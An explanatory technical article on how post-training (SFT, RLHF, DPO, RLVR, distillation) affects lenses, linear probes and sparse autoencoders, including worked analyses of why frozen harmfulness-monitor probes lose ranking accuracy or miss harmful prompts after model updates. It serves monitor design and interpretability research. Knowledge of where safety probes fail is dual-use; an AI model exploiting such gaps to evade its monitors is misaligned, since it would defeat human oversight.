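# How the data and method of post-training change what can be read from a language model's internal representations

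## Legibility, post-training and three ways to read a model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything that comes after, and it turns the base model into a chat assistant, a coding agent or a model that solves mathematics problems. A checkpoint is one saved set of the model's weights. Checkpoints that share a base model are called siblings, and the base model counts as a sibling too.

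As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, its internal representations, and researchers have built tools that turn these numbers into something a person can interpret. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a Google team with adding probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to production deployments of Gemini, Google's language model. But developers fit each tool to one checkpoint, a saved version of a model, and models keep changing. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), developers usually train a safety monitor once, on the original model, and leave it unchanged when they later compress or retrain the model. If someone trains a probe to flag harmful requests and a colleague then trains the model further on code, mathematics or chat, the probe will still return scores, but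 a high score may no longer indicate a harmful request. A new probe fitted to the new checkpoint may not do as well as the old probe did on the old one.

### Activations and the residual stream

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of several dozen layers of similar design. For each token position the model keeps one vector (1,600 numbers long in the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019), and each layer adds something to it. The layer's attention part brings in information from earlier positions. Its MLP part, a small network of its own, transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step as

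$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The vector at layer $\ell$ is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream; here an activation is its value at one layer and one position.

The choice of token position matters as much as the choice of layer, because activations at a position can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. Duan takes activations at the last token of the prompt, the only prompt position where the model has processed the whole request.

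### Vocabulary lenses

After its last layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$. The result is one number, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a final step converts logits into probabilities. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed doing the same thing early. The logit lens, as nostalgebraist's post *interpreting GPT* (2020) named it, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation:

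$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 processes a passage that begins "We train GPT-3, an aut". The top guess for the rest of the word is "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and changes to the correct "oregressive" at later layers.

Because the logit lens has no parameters to fit, it takes little compute, but it works only where intermediate activations are already in the format that the output matrix expects. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same thing, and the lens would fail. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found real models on which the lens does badly. For two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token.

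Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned offset $b_\ell$ that translate its activations into the final layer's format:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21, whereas the tuned lens gives sensible continuations much earlier.

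Researchers usually score a lens by this divergence or by perplexity, which falls as the lens gives more probability to the token that comes next. A third score, bias, measures how much the lens's average probabilities for vocabulary items differ from the final layer's. Belrose and colleagues put the logit lens's bias at four to five bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of a very small and a very large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. All three scores concern the next token. An activation might carry the information that the user is a child, but if no word for "child" is a likely continuation, a lens with excellent perplexity would not show it. The tuned lens is also trained to match the model's final output from earlier layers, and Barez and colleagues report that it skips intermediate steps more aggressively than the logit lens does, so a lens can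 score better while showing less of the computation.

### Linear probes

A probe starts from a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects examples with and without it, records the model's activation $x$ on each, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

comes out high for positive examples and low for negative ones. A logistic probe then turns the score into a probability. With a toy activation of two numbers, $x = (1, 0.5)$, and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the score is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Duan's harmfulness monitor is a probe of this kind, fitted on at most a thousand labelled prompts, with 30 per cent of them held back for testing.

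The usual metric is accuracy or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it ignores the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. Shire and Kim (2026) stress in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that a model update that raises every score equally leaves AUC unchanged but can still push harmless prompts above that threshold.

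A high AUC also does not establish which property the probe has detected. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that sorts nouns from verbs, which may be responding to the identity of each word, since that mostly determines its category. A control task is a partial safeguard. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the real probe's success may be due more to the classifier's flexibility than to anything in the activations. The control does not rule out a real property that correlates with the intended one. To test for that, the researcher has to build examples in which the two are not correlated.

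### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of many directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder first computes a strength for every feature, and the TopK step keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then adds up the surviving features in proportion to their strengths:

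$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

If a dictionary had only five features, with strengths 0.9, 0.1, 2.3, −0.4 and 1.2, and $k$ were 2, the rebuilt activation would be 2.3 times the third direction plus 1.2 times the fifth, plus the constant $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Real dictionaries are far larger; the biggest that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations of GPT-4, has 16 million features. Older designs keep every positive strength and add a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss, which also shrinks the strengths. JumpReLU designs learn a separate threshold for each feature. With any of these designs, a person or another model still has to interpret each feature, normally from the texts on which it is most active. A crosscoder learns a joint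 dictionary for two or more models, so that researchers can compare them feature by feature.

The standard score is unexplained variance, the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. Zero means perfect reconstruction and one means no better than the average. Gao and colleagues point out that a good score does not guarantee interpretability, because an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could store a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly without containing any interesting structure. So researchers also replace the true activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. How large the damage seems depends on the comparison. The 16-million-feature dictionary recovers 98.2 per cent of the performance GPT-4 loses when the activation is deleted, but with the reconstruction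 in place GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

Neither figure measures how well the features capture a particular concept. To test that, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable probe to every feature for each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and kept the best one for each task. Even a feature that seems to match a concept can mislead. They cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly for this feature, although it also covers a great many cases where the feature is inactive.

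### Legibility as a relation

A lens, a probe and a dictionary can give different results on the same activation, so describing a model as legible is incomplete without naming the concept and the tool. Here, a concept is legible in a model, with a given kind of tool, to the extent that a tool of that kind fitted on that model picks out the concept in examples not used for fitting. This definition relies on distinctions made in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Information can be present in an activation without being linearly decodable, and when a linear decoder fails, one can still ask how complex a decoder has to be. In one case the survey describes, a non-linear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so within the same model that structure was less legible with the linear tool.

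The definition refers to a tool fitted on the model being read, so the two questions in the opening example can have different answers. Call the original checkpoint A and the retrained one B. A tool fitted on A and applied unchanged to B is frozen, and a tool of the same kind fitted again on B is refitted. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use the terms this way in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose a harm probe has an AUC of 0.95 on A, the frozen probe scores 0.80 on B, and a refitted probe scores 0.94 on B, with the same text, layer and number of labelled examples in all three measurements. The drop to 0.80 is a serious problem for the operator of the monitor, but harmfulness is almost as legible in B as in A. A researcher who saw only the 0.80 would wrongly conclude that training had obscured it. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that even when these conditions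 are the same, the gap between frozen and refitted scores does not divide neatly into a part due to moved directions and a part due to lost information.

Freezing and refitting mean different things for each tool. The logit lens has no fitted parameters, so freezing it can only mean keeping A's output matrix, though most researchers use B's own. When Belrose and colleagues carry a tuned lens from a base model to its chat version, they keep the learned translation but use the chat model's output matrix, so only part of the lens is frozen. Refitting a dictionary produces a new list of features that still have to be named, and feature 4,012 in the old list has no automatic counterpart in the new one. A frozen dictionary keeps its feature names, but they may no longer apply.

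Information can also be legible without being used, because later layers may ignore what a probe easily recovers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that is decodable from information that the rest of the network can exploit. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separates what a model represents from how it turns this into an answer, and finds that probes do well on some judgments that the model itself answers poorly.

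Such a gap can arise even when the model loses no information on its way to the output, as a short example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model's logits for answers 0 and 1 be $0$ and $Z - 2$, respectively. The second logit is −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the internal state can be right in every case where the model is wrong, yet the second logit still determines $Z$ exactly. The error arises only when the model chooses the answer with the larger logit.

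Showing use takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher removes from an activation $h$ its component along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and lets the model carry on from there. If its behaviour gets worse, the removed component mattered. If nothing changes, the model may have been relying on another copy of the same information, so the test is much better at establishing use than at ruling it out.

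### What happens in post-training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses, which people or another model may have written. Training uses next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on prompts paired with these responses, and usually only the response tokens count towards the loss.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices. The language model then writes its own responses, and training makes the ones with high predicted reward more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint normally limits the changes.

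Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed copy of it from before DPO, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the fixed copy holds the model back. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the fixed copy. In its basic form DPO generates no new text and works through a fixed file of pairs.

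Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or the program passes its tests. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to one problem and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how its reward compares with the group's average. The check normally covers only the outcome, so the wording of the reasoning can change.

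Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher, usually a larger model. The student may learn to match the teacher's full probability distribution at each token, or it may learn from text that the teacher generated. The second method is a form of SFT, and many released "reasoning" models were trained this way.

### What "domain" bundles together

Researchers often sort siblings by domain, into chat, code and mathematics models, but a difference in legibility between these models may have causes other than subject matter. Typical chat data consist of short turns between special marker tokens, while typical mathematics data contain pages of formulas and worked steps. Paid annotators may have written the chat responses, while a larger model may have written the mathematics solutions, or the mathematics model may have learned from its own attempts. One model may be trained with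 DPO and the other with RLVR. One run may last a few hundred steps and the other many thousands, and a longer run can change the weights more. The two models may also start from different checkpoints, because developers often train a base model further on mathematical text before post-training begins.

That makes six variables (topic, format, author of the responses, objective, number of steps and starting checkpoint), and if a probe does worse on the mathematics model, any of them could be the cause. Shire and Kim had a smaller version of this problem. Their frozen probes performed differently on two batches of publicly released updates, but the batches differed both in the kind of update and in how the prompt reached the model, so they did not attribute the difference to the kind of update. Staged releases help control for the starting checkpoint. The developers of the open model OLMo-2-7B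 published the base model and a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, so every stage descends from the same base. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured probes along this sequence but still treat their comparisons as observational, because each stage begins where the last one ended, and its objective, data and length change together.

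## Why a fixed tool can survive or fail when the model changes

Whichever of these variables is at work, post-training can affect a frozen probe or dictionary only by changing the activations that go into it. (A lens also depends on the output matrix.) For an input $x$, write $h_A(x)$ for the activation in the original checkpoint, $h_B(x)$ for the activation at the same layer and position in the retrained one, and

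$$\delta(x) = h_B(x) - h_A(x).$$

The damage depends less on how long $\delta$ is than on where it points and whether it is the same for every input.

### The same outputs from different activations

A frozen tool can fail completely even when the model has lost no information. Suppose a final-layer activation is $(3, 1)$, and the output matrix has the row $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "dog". The logits are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". In a second checkpoint, the two numbers in the activation are swapped, as are the two columns of the matrix. The activation is now $(1, 3)$ and the row for "cat" is $(0, 1)$, so the logits are still 3 and 1. But the old matrix applied to the new activation gives "dog", and a probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and no offset, which scored the old activation at 2, scores the new one at −2. A probe refitted to the second checkpoint would work as well as the old probe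 did on the first.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove the general version for the final layer. Write the logits as $\Lambda h$. If two models give the same logits on every input, and if their activations and output matrices make use of every dimension, then there is exactly one invertible matrix $M$ such that

$$h_B = M h_A, \qquad \Lambda_B = \Lambda_A M^{-1}.$$

Every linear probe on the first model then has an exact counterpart on the second, with weights that compensate for $M$. A refitted dictionary may not match the original in this way, because fitting minimises a squared distance and $M$ can stretch some directions more than others.

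The theorem shows that a model's coordinates could be replaced entirely, but fine-tuning is unlikely to do this because it starts from the old weights and changes them in small steps.

### What a rotation costs a probe

On the retrained checkpoint, a frozen probe's score is the old score plus $w \cdot \delta(x)$, where $\delta(x)$ is the shift in the activation. Movement at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions of this kind, which Lee and Kondor call probe-invisible. Most other directions are nearly at right angles to $w$, since the average absolute cosine between $w$ and a random direction is about $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)}$, or 0.0125. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions, the average benign activation moved by 29 units, measured in standard deviations of the coordinates.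 After 25 steps on safety data, it moved by 51. Along the probe's direction, the two shifts were about 0.04 and 2.1 units, so the shift from safety data was less than twice as long overall but changed the probe's score about fifty times as much.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the cost of a rotation in an idealised case. Suppose that the activations of harmful and harmless prompts form two round Gaussian clouds with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and that their centres lie $d'\sigma$ apart, along $w$. Take one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ (for a $w$ of length one), and AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

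$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let post-training turn the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ away from $w$. Seen along $w$, the centres are only $d'\sigma\cos\theta$ apart, while the clouds, being round, are as wide as before. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation.

An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to $d' = 2.33$. A rotation of 30 degrees multiplies $d'$ by the cosine of the angle, 0.87, which leaves 2.01 and an AUC of about 0.92. At 60 degrees the AUC is 0.79, and at 90 degrees the probe does no better than chance. A rotation of 10 degrees lowers the AUC only from 0.950 to 0.947, because the cosine is nearly flat around zero.

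The rule gives the share of the new checkpoint's separation that a frozen probe keeps, and that separation may differ from the old one. Suppose post-training leaves the separation of 2.33 along $w$ unchanged and adds a separation of 1.34 at right angles to it. The class direction turns by 30 degrees, yet the frozen probe still has an AUC of 0.95. It only misses the improvement to 0.97 that a refitted probe would get. Real clouds are also not round. If these were three times as wide in the added direction as along $w$, even a refitted probe would gain little from the addition, and the frozen one would keep 98 per cent of the available separation. The same angle can therefore occur with a visible loss or with none. On four models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Tsatsos found that frozen probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more of the separation than $\cos\theta$ predicts.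 On instruction-tuned models, they kept more than predicted in some cases and less in others.

### Why ranking can survive while a threshold fails

If $\delta$ is the same vector for every input, every score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, so AUC stays the same but a fixed threshold can fail. If all activations grow by the same factor, the effect is similar because the scores spread out but keep their order.

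Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, so that 1 per cent of these prompts raise an alarm. If every score rises by 1, the false-positive rate becomes 9 per cent. If the standard deviation also grows by a fifth, the rate becomes 13 per cent. The same shift of 1 raises a 5 per cent false-positive rate only fivefold, compared with ninefold for the 1 per cent rate, because the looser threshold lies where scores are more common.

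Shire and Kim's most extreme case looks much like this. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the false-positive rate of a frozen probe rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent while its AUC fell by 0.0058. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent target instead, the rate rose only about fivefold. To test whether a shift and a change of spread are enough to explain such failures, they replaced each old benign score $s$ by

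$$\mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0, \sigma_0$ and $\mu_1, \sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before and after the update. In a second set of 63 comparisons, this reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the shift alone did so in 73 per cent. The formula uses the new scores' own mean and spread, so it explains a change after the fact and cannot forecast one.

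Keeping the old threshold after an update can also make the probe miss more harmful prompts. Between two instruction-tuned versions of the same model, scores fell relative to the threshold, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, although the AUC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973). Choosing a new threshold from benign prompts brings the false-positive rate back to its target, but it cannot restore lost separation between harmful and benign prompts. In the Mistral-7B case above, the probe caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update.

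Psychologists who study human judgment distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells cases apart, from criterion, which is how readily the judge gives one answer rather than another. Laubrock applies the same distinction to language models' answers. A general leaning towards one answer is a matter of criterion, so it cannot make a judge rank cases in the reverse of their true order.

Ranking gets worse when $w \cdot \delta(x)$ differs between the classes, or varies so much from prompt to prompt that the classes' scores overlap more. Duan found that the AUC of frozen probes fell by 0.05 or more in 43 per cent of comparisons after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Retrained probes recovered most of the loss.

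### Features that switch on and off

A dictionary compares an activation with thousands of directions at once, so movement that one probe misses will usually register somewhere. Suppose an activation has length 100 in both checkpoints and the cosine between the two versions is 0.96. That sounds like near-identity, but the distance between them is

$$100 \times \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 28,$$

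more than a quarter of the activation's length.

The effect on the features depends on how this displacement is distributed. Suppose the model has 1,152 dimensions, like Google's small model Gemma 3 1B, and every feature has a threshold of 5, so that a feature at 12 is active and one at 3 is inactive. If the displacement is spread evenly over all dimensions, its component along a typical feature is $28/\sqrt{1152}$, or about 0.8, and neither feature switches. If it is split equally among ten perpendicular feature directions, each of those features moves by about 9. The first feature can then drop to 3 and switch off, and the second can rise to 12 and switch on, even though the cosine is 0.96 in both cases.

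Features close to their threshold can switch on or off even when the displacement is evenly spread. If one in a thousand of a dictionary's 262,144 features lies within 0.8 of its threshold, about 260 features could switch. How abruptly their outputs change depends on the dictionary's design. In a JumpReLU dictionary, a feature that crosses its threshold by rising from 4.9 to 5.1 jumps from an output of zero to 5.1. In older designs without a separate threshold, a feature that has just become active has an output near zero. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can switch off even if its own value hasn't changed, because another feature's value has risen above it.

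In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured activation cosines of at least 0.96 after fine-tuning, but feature cosines as low as 0.56, and interprets the contrast as a sign that training rewrites narrow parts of the activation space. The displacement was concentrated in places, with a single direction accounting for 68 to 89 per cent of its variance at layer 7. But features changed less at layer 7 than at layer 22 because the displacement was much smaller (a cosine of 0.996 corresponds to a displacement of 9 per cent of the activation's length), so concentration alone does not predict how much features change.

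Part of the contrast may also be arithmetic. Activations usually share a large constant component, and a dictionary of this type subtracts a constant before it computes features. Suppose that each activation has length 100 and the shared component has length 95. The token-specific part, perpendicular to the shared one, then has length 31, and a cosine of 0.96 between two full vectors means a cosine of 0.59 between their token-specific parts. A fair comparison would subtract the average activation before computing the cosine.

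### Outlier activations

A few coordinates can dominate such measurements. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single values of about 2,600 in Meta's LLaMA2-7B, where the median size is 0.2. These values occur in two fixed dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero broke the model, but setting them to their averages left its perplexity unchanged, so they act as constants that the model needs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same constancy in Qwen3-4B, where the activation vector at such a token keeps almost the same direction across inputs and later layers. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version have these large values at the same kinds of token, so post-training does not necessarily move them.

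Two activations have a cosine above 0.999 if they share one coordinate of 2,600 and their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated and about 0.5 in size. A modest change in a large coordinate can also outweigh everything else. In one family of models, unscaled cosines between class directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used, which Tsatsos attributes to such coordinates. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the cosine removes most of this instability.

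The standard score for dictionaries, the share of variance left unexplained, has the same weakness. Suppose one token in 128 carries an outlier of 2,600 and the others vary by about 32 around their mean. A dictionary that rebuilt only the outlier, but did so perfectly, would leave about 2 per cent of the variance unexplained. Developers of several released dictionaries therefore exclude start, end and padding tokens, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports unexplained variance on content separately from the total. If post-training changes the size of an outlier, the total can change a lot while the features for ordinary text stay the same.

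### Lenses and late predictions

A lens has a second moving part. If $h$ now stands for the activation after layer normalisation, the change in the lens's logits is

$$\Lambda_B h_B - \Lambda_A h_A = \Lambda_A (h_B - h_A) + (\Lambda_B - \Lambda_A)\, h_B.$$

The first term comes from the activation and the second from the output matrix. A researcher can isolate the first term by applying the old matrix to the new activations. In the "cat" and "dog" example, both terms are large and cancel exactly, so neither alone measures a loss.

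Even with the right output matrix, a lens at a middle layer shows only what the model would output if it stopped there. Suppose the matrix uses only the first number of an activation, with a weight of 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". At layer 20 the activation is $(0, 4)$, so the lens gives both words a logit of 0. At layer 28 an MLP copies the second number into the first, and the logits become 4 and −4. A probe on the second number would have given the answer at layer 20. Alternatively, the information may still be at an earlier token at layer 20 and only later be moved to the final position by attention. In that case, a probe at layer 20 would find the answer at the earlier token but not at the final position.

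*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) defines the convergence gap as the KL divergence between the prediction decoded from a layer and the model's final prediction. Zhou finds that the gap stays larger until later in the network in instruction-tuned models than in their base models. This result describes when a prediction takes shape, but leaves open whether earlier layers already contained the information behind it.

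A drop in a model's accuracy also does not necessarily mean that its representations have become worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a model's recall accuracy fall from 0.59 to 0.51 over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while refitted probes showed no detectable trend. They note that the absence of a trend does not prove the information stayed constant.

### Predictions for light, heavy, narrow and broad training

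These mechanisms respond differently to the amount of change, which gives predictions to test on real checkpoints. For small angles, the separation lost to a rotation grows with the square of the angle, so a 5-degree rotation loses only 0.4 per cent and a 10-degree rotation 1.5 per cent. Thresholds are more sensitive to small changes, and a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations raises a false-positive rate from 1 to 1.7 per cent. The number of features that switch should grow roughly in proportion to the displacement. As training gets heavier, thresholds and individual features should become unreliable before rankings do. It would count against this account if a frozen probe ranked badly on a lightly trained sibling model while its threshold held.

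How "heavy" a stage of training is should be measured by how much it changes the activations, because the number of steps is a poor substitute. In Shire and Kim's fine-tunes, the average activation was further from its starting point after 25 steps than after 400. By this measure, the first stage after the base model may be the heavy one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe direction in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model has a cosine similarity of 0.72 between the base and post-trained checkpoints, but at least 0.998 among the later stages. If so, most of any decline in the performance of a tool fitted on the base model should happen during SFT, and a tool fitted after SFT should keep working through the later stages.

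Narrow training data should shift activations by a large, constant amount. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that models trained on a single theme, such as false facts about baking, show such a shift even on unrelated web text, and that decoding it produces words from the training topic. Mixing pretraining text into the data mostly removed the shift. If this holds generally, narrow training should make the thresholds of unrelated probes inaccurate but preserve their ranking of inputs, switch the same features on or off in every text, and bias a lens's output towards the same few words. Broad data should produce a $\delta$ that varies more between inputs, so setting a new threshold should restore less of a probe's accuracy. However, the evidence for the constant shift comes from the first five tokens of each text, whereas a monitor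 often reads the last token of a prompt, where the shift may be weaker. Narrow training on the probe's own concept should also be an exception to the constant shift, because it is likely to move positive and negative examples differently.

Heavier instruction tuning should make predictions appear at later layers when read with a lens, but it should not make refitted probes less accurate. If refitted probes also get worse at the same layers, both at the last token and at earlier ones, loss of information is the better explanation.

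## Sparse dictionaries on released chat, code and mathematics models

Sparse dictionaries are convenient for a first check of these mechanisms on released models, because people already reuse them across checkpoints. Fitting a good dictionary can take billions of tokens, so developers often fit one on a base model and leave users to try it on models trained from that base. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, but six of the seven have only dictionaries fitted on the base checkpoint. Anyone who uses these to read a chat version is using a frozen dictionary, fitted before post-training and not updated since.

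Most of the tests measure unexplained variance and added loss. Added loss is the rise in the model's next-token loss when the rebuilt activation replaces the true one. An error adds to the loss only if later layers respond to it.

### From base model to chat model

In 2024 researchers ran the first such tests on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each pair, they fitted one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, using the same middle layer and the same pretraining text, and then swapped the dictionaries. Mistral's chat version has a loss of 1.70 when unmodified and 10.37 when the activation at that layer is deleted. Its loss was nearly the same with the base model's dictionary as with its own, although the base model's dictionary needed more active features per token. Qwen gave similar results. The dictionaries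 did not transfer on Gemma, which the researchers attributed to the weights of its chat version being unusually far from those of its base model.

The good results hold only after a filter. Frozen dictionaries could not rebuild activations with very large norms, and the resulting errors cascaded through the later layers, so the researchers left these activations out. They made up less than 1 per cent of the total in every model. In base Mistral-7B, 63 per cent of them were at the start-of-text token and 26 per cent at the first line break; in the chat version, the start token accounted for 53 per cent and line breaks for 46. Qwen changed more. All the outliers in its base model were at the start token, while in the chat version 71 per cent were elsewhere in the first ten positions. LLaMA2-7B keeps its outliers at the same kinds of token after post-training, but evidently not every model does.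 (A short further fit on the chat model's activations made the filter unnecessary for Mistral.)

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, repeated the test on the next generation of Gemma, and this time the base model's dictionaries also worked on the chat model. Their release covers every layer of the 2B and 9B base models and includes dictionaries fitted on the 9B chat model at layers 9, 20 and 31. They had the chat model answer 1,024 prompts and reconstructed the activations on its answers with both kinds of dictionary. The base dictionaries increased the model's loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger.

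They speculate that post-training mostly re-weights old features and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little influence on the next token. This could produce the gap, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100, of which the base dictionary misses 10. If the chat model adds a feature with a variance of 5 that the dictionary lacks, unexplained variance rises from 10 to about 14 per cent (15 out of 105). If later layers barely use the new feature, the loss hardly changes. However, old features that turned slightly, into directions that later layers ignore, would have the same effect, so the gap is consistent with the hypothesis but does not establish it. The chat dictionaries were also an imperfect standard, because Lieberum and colleagues had fitted them on pretraining documents placed between chat markers and not on real conversations.

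Added loss is also a flawed measure of transfer. Inserting a base dictionary sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on the user's half of the conversation. Lieberum and colleagues point out that post-training does not teach a model to predict what users write, so its predictions there are not at their best and a disturbance can improve them. Similarly, *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that one dictionary fitted on Llama-3.1-8B added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's. The paper warns against concluding that the dictionary suits the chat model better, since the chat model's tasks may be more robust to the disturbance.

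*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a Gemma Scope dictionary on base Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using the same 409,000 tokens of web text. The dictionary added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. It transferred in the sense that it raised loss by about the same amount on both models, but both increases are high. If the losses are in nats, the usual unit, each increase multiplies perplexity by about 2.4.

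These tests mostly concern middle layers, and the last layers may be different. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly left to right. The researchers fitted one dictionary on the base model and one on the instruction-tuned version with identical settings, then inserted both into the tuned version. The two dictionaries behaved almost identically at five layers, from layer 1 to layer 23, but not at the deepest layer. That layer feeds the output directly, so a change in what the model predicts has to show up there.

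### How much is due to the text

Base dictionaries are usually fitted on web pages, while chat models usually process conversations, so applying a base dictionary unchanged to a chat model changes both the model and the kind of text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They used six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. For each base model, they fitted TopK dictionaries on 2 billion tokens of web text, at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of the model's depth. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, of which 100 were active at a time. They then computed unexplained variance for the base model on web text, the base model on conversations and the chat model on conversations.

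Going from web text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3. By these figures, the change of text had about twice the effect of post-training. Researchers who measured only the chat model on conversations would have attributed all 7 or 8 points to post-training.

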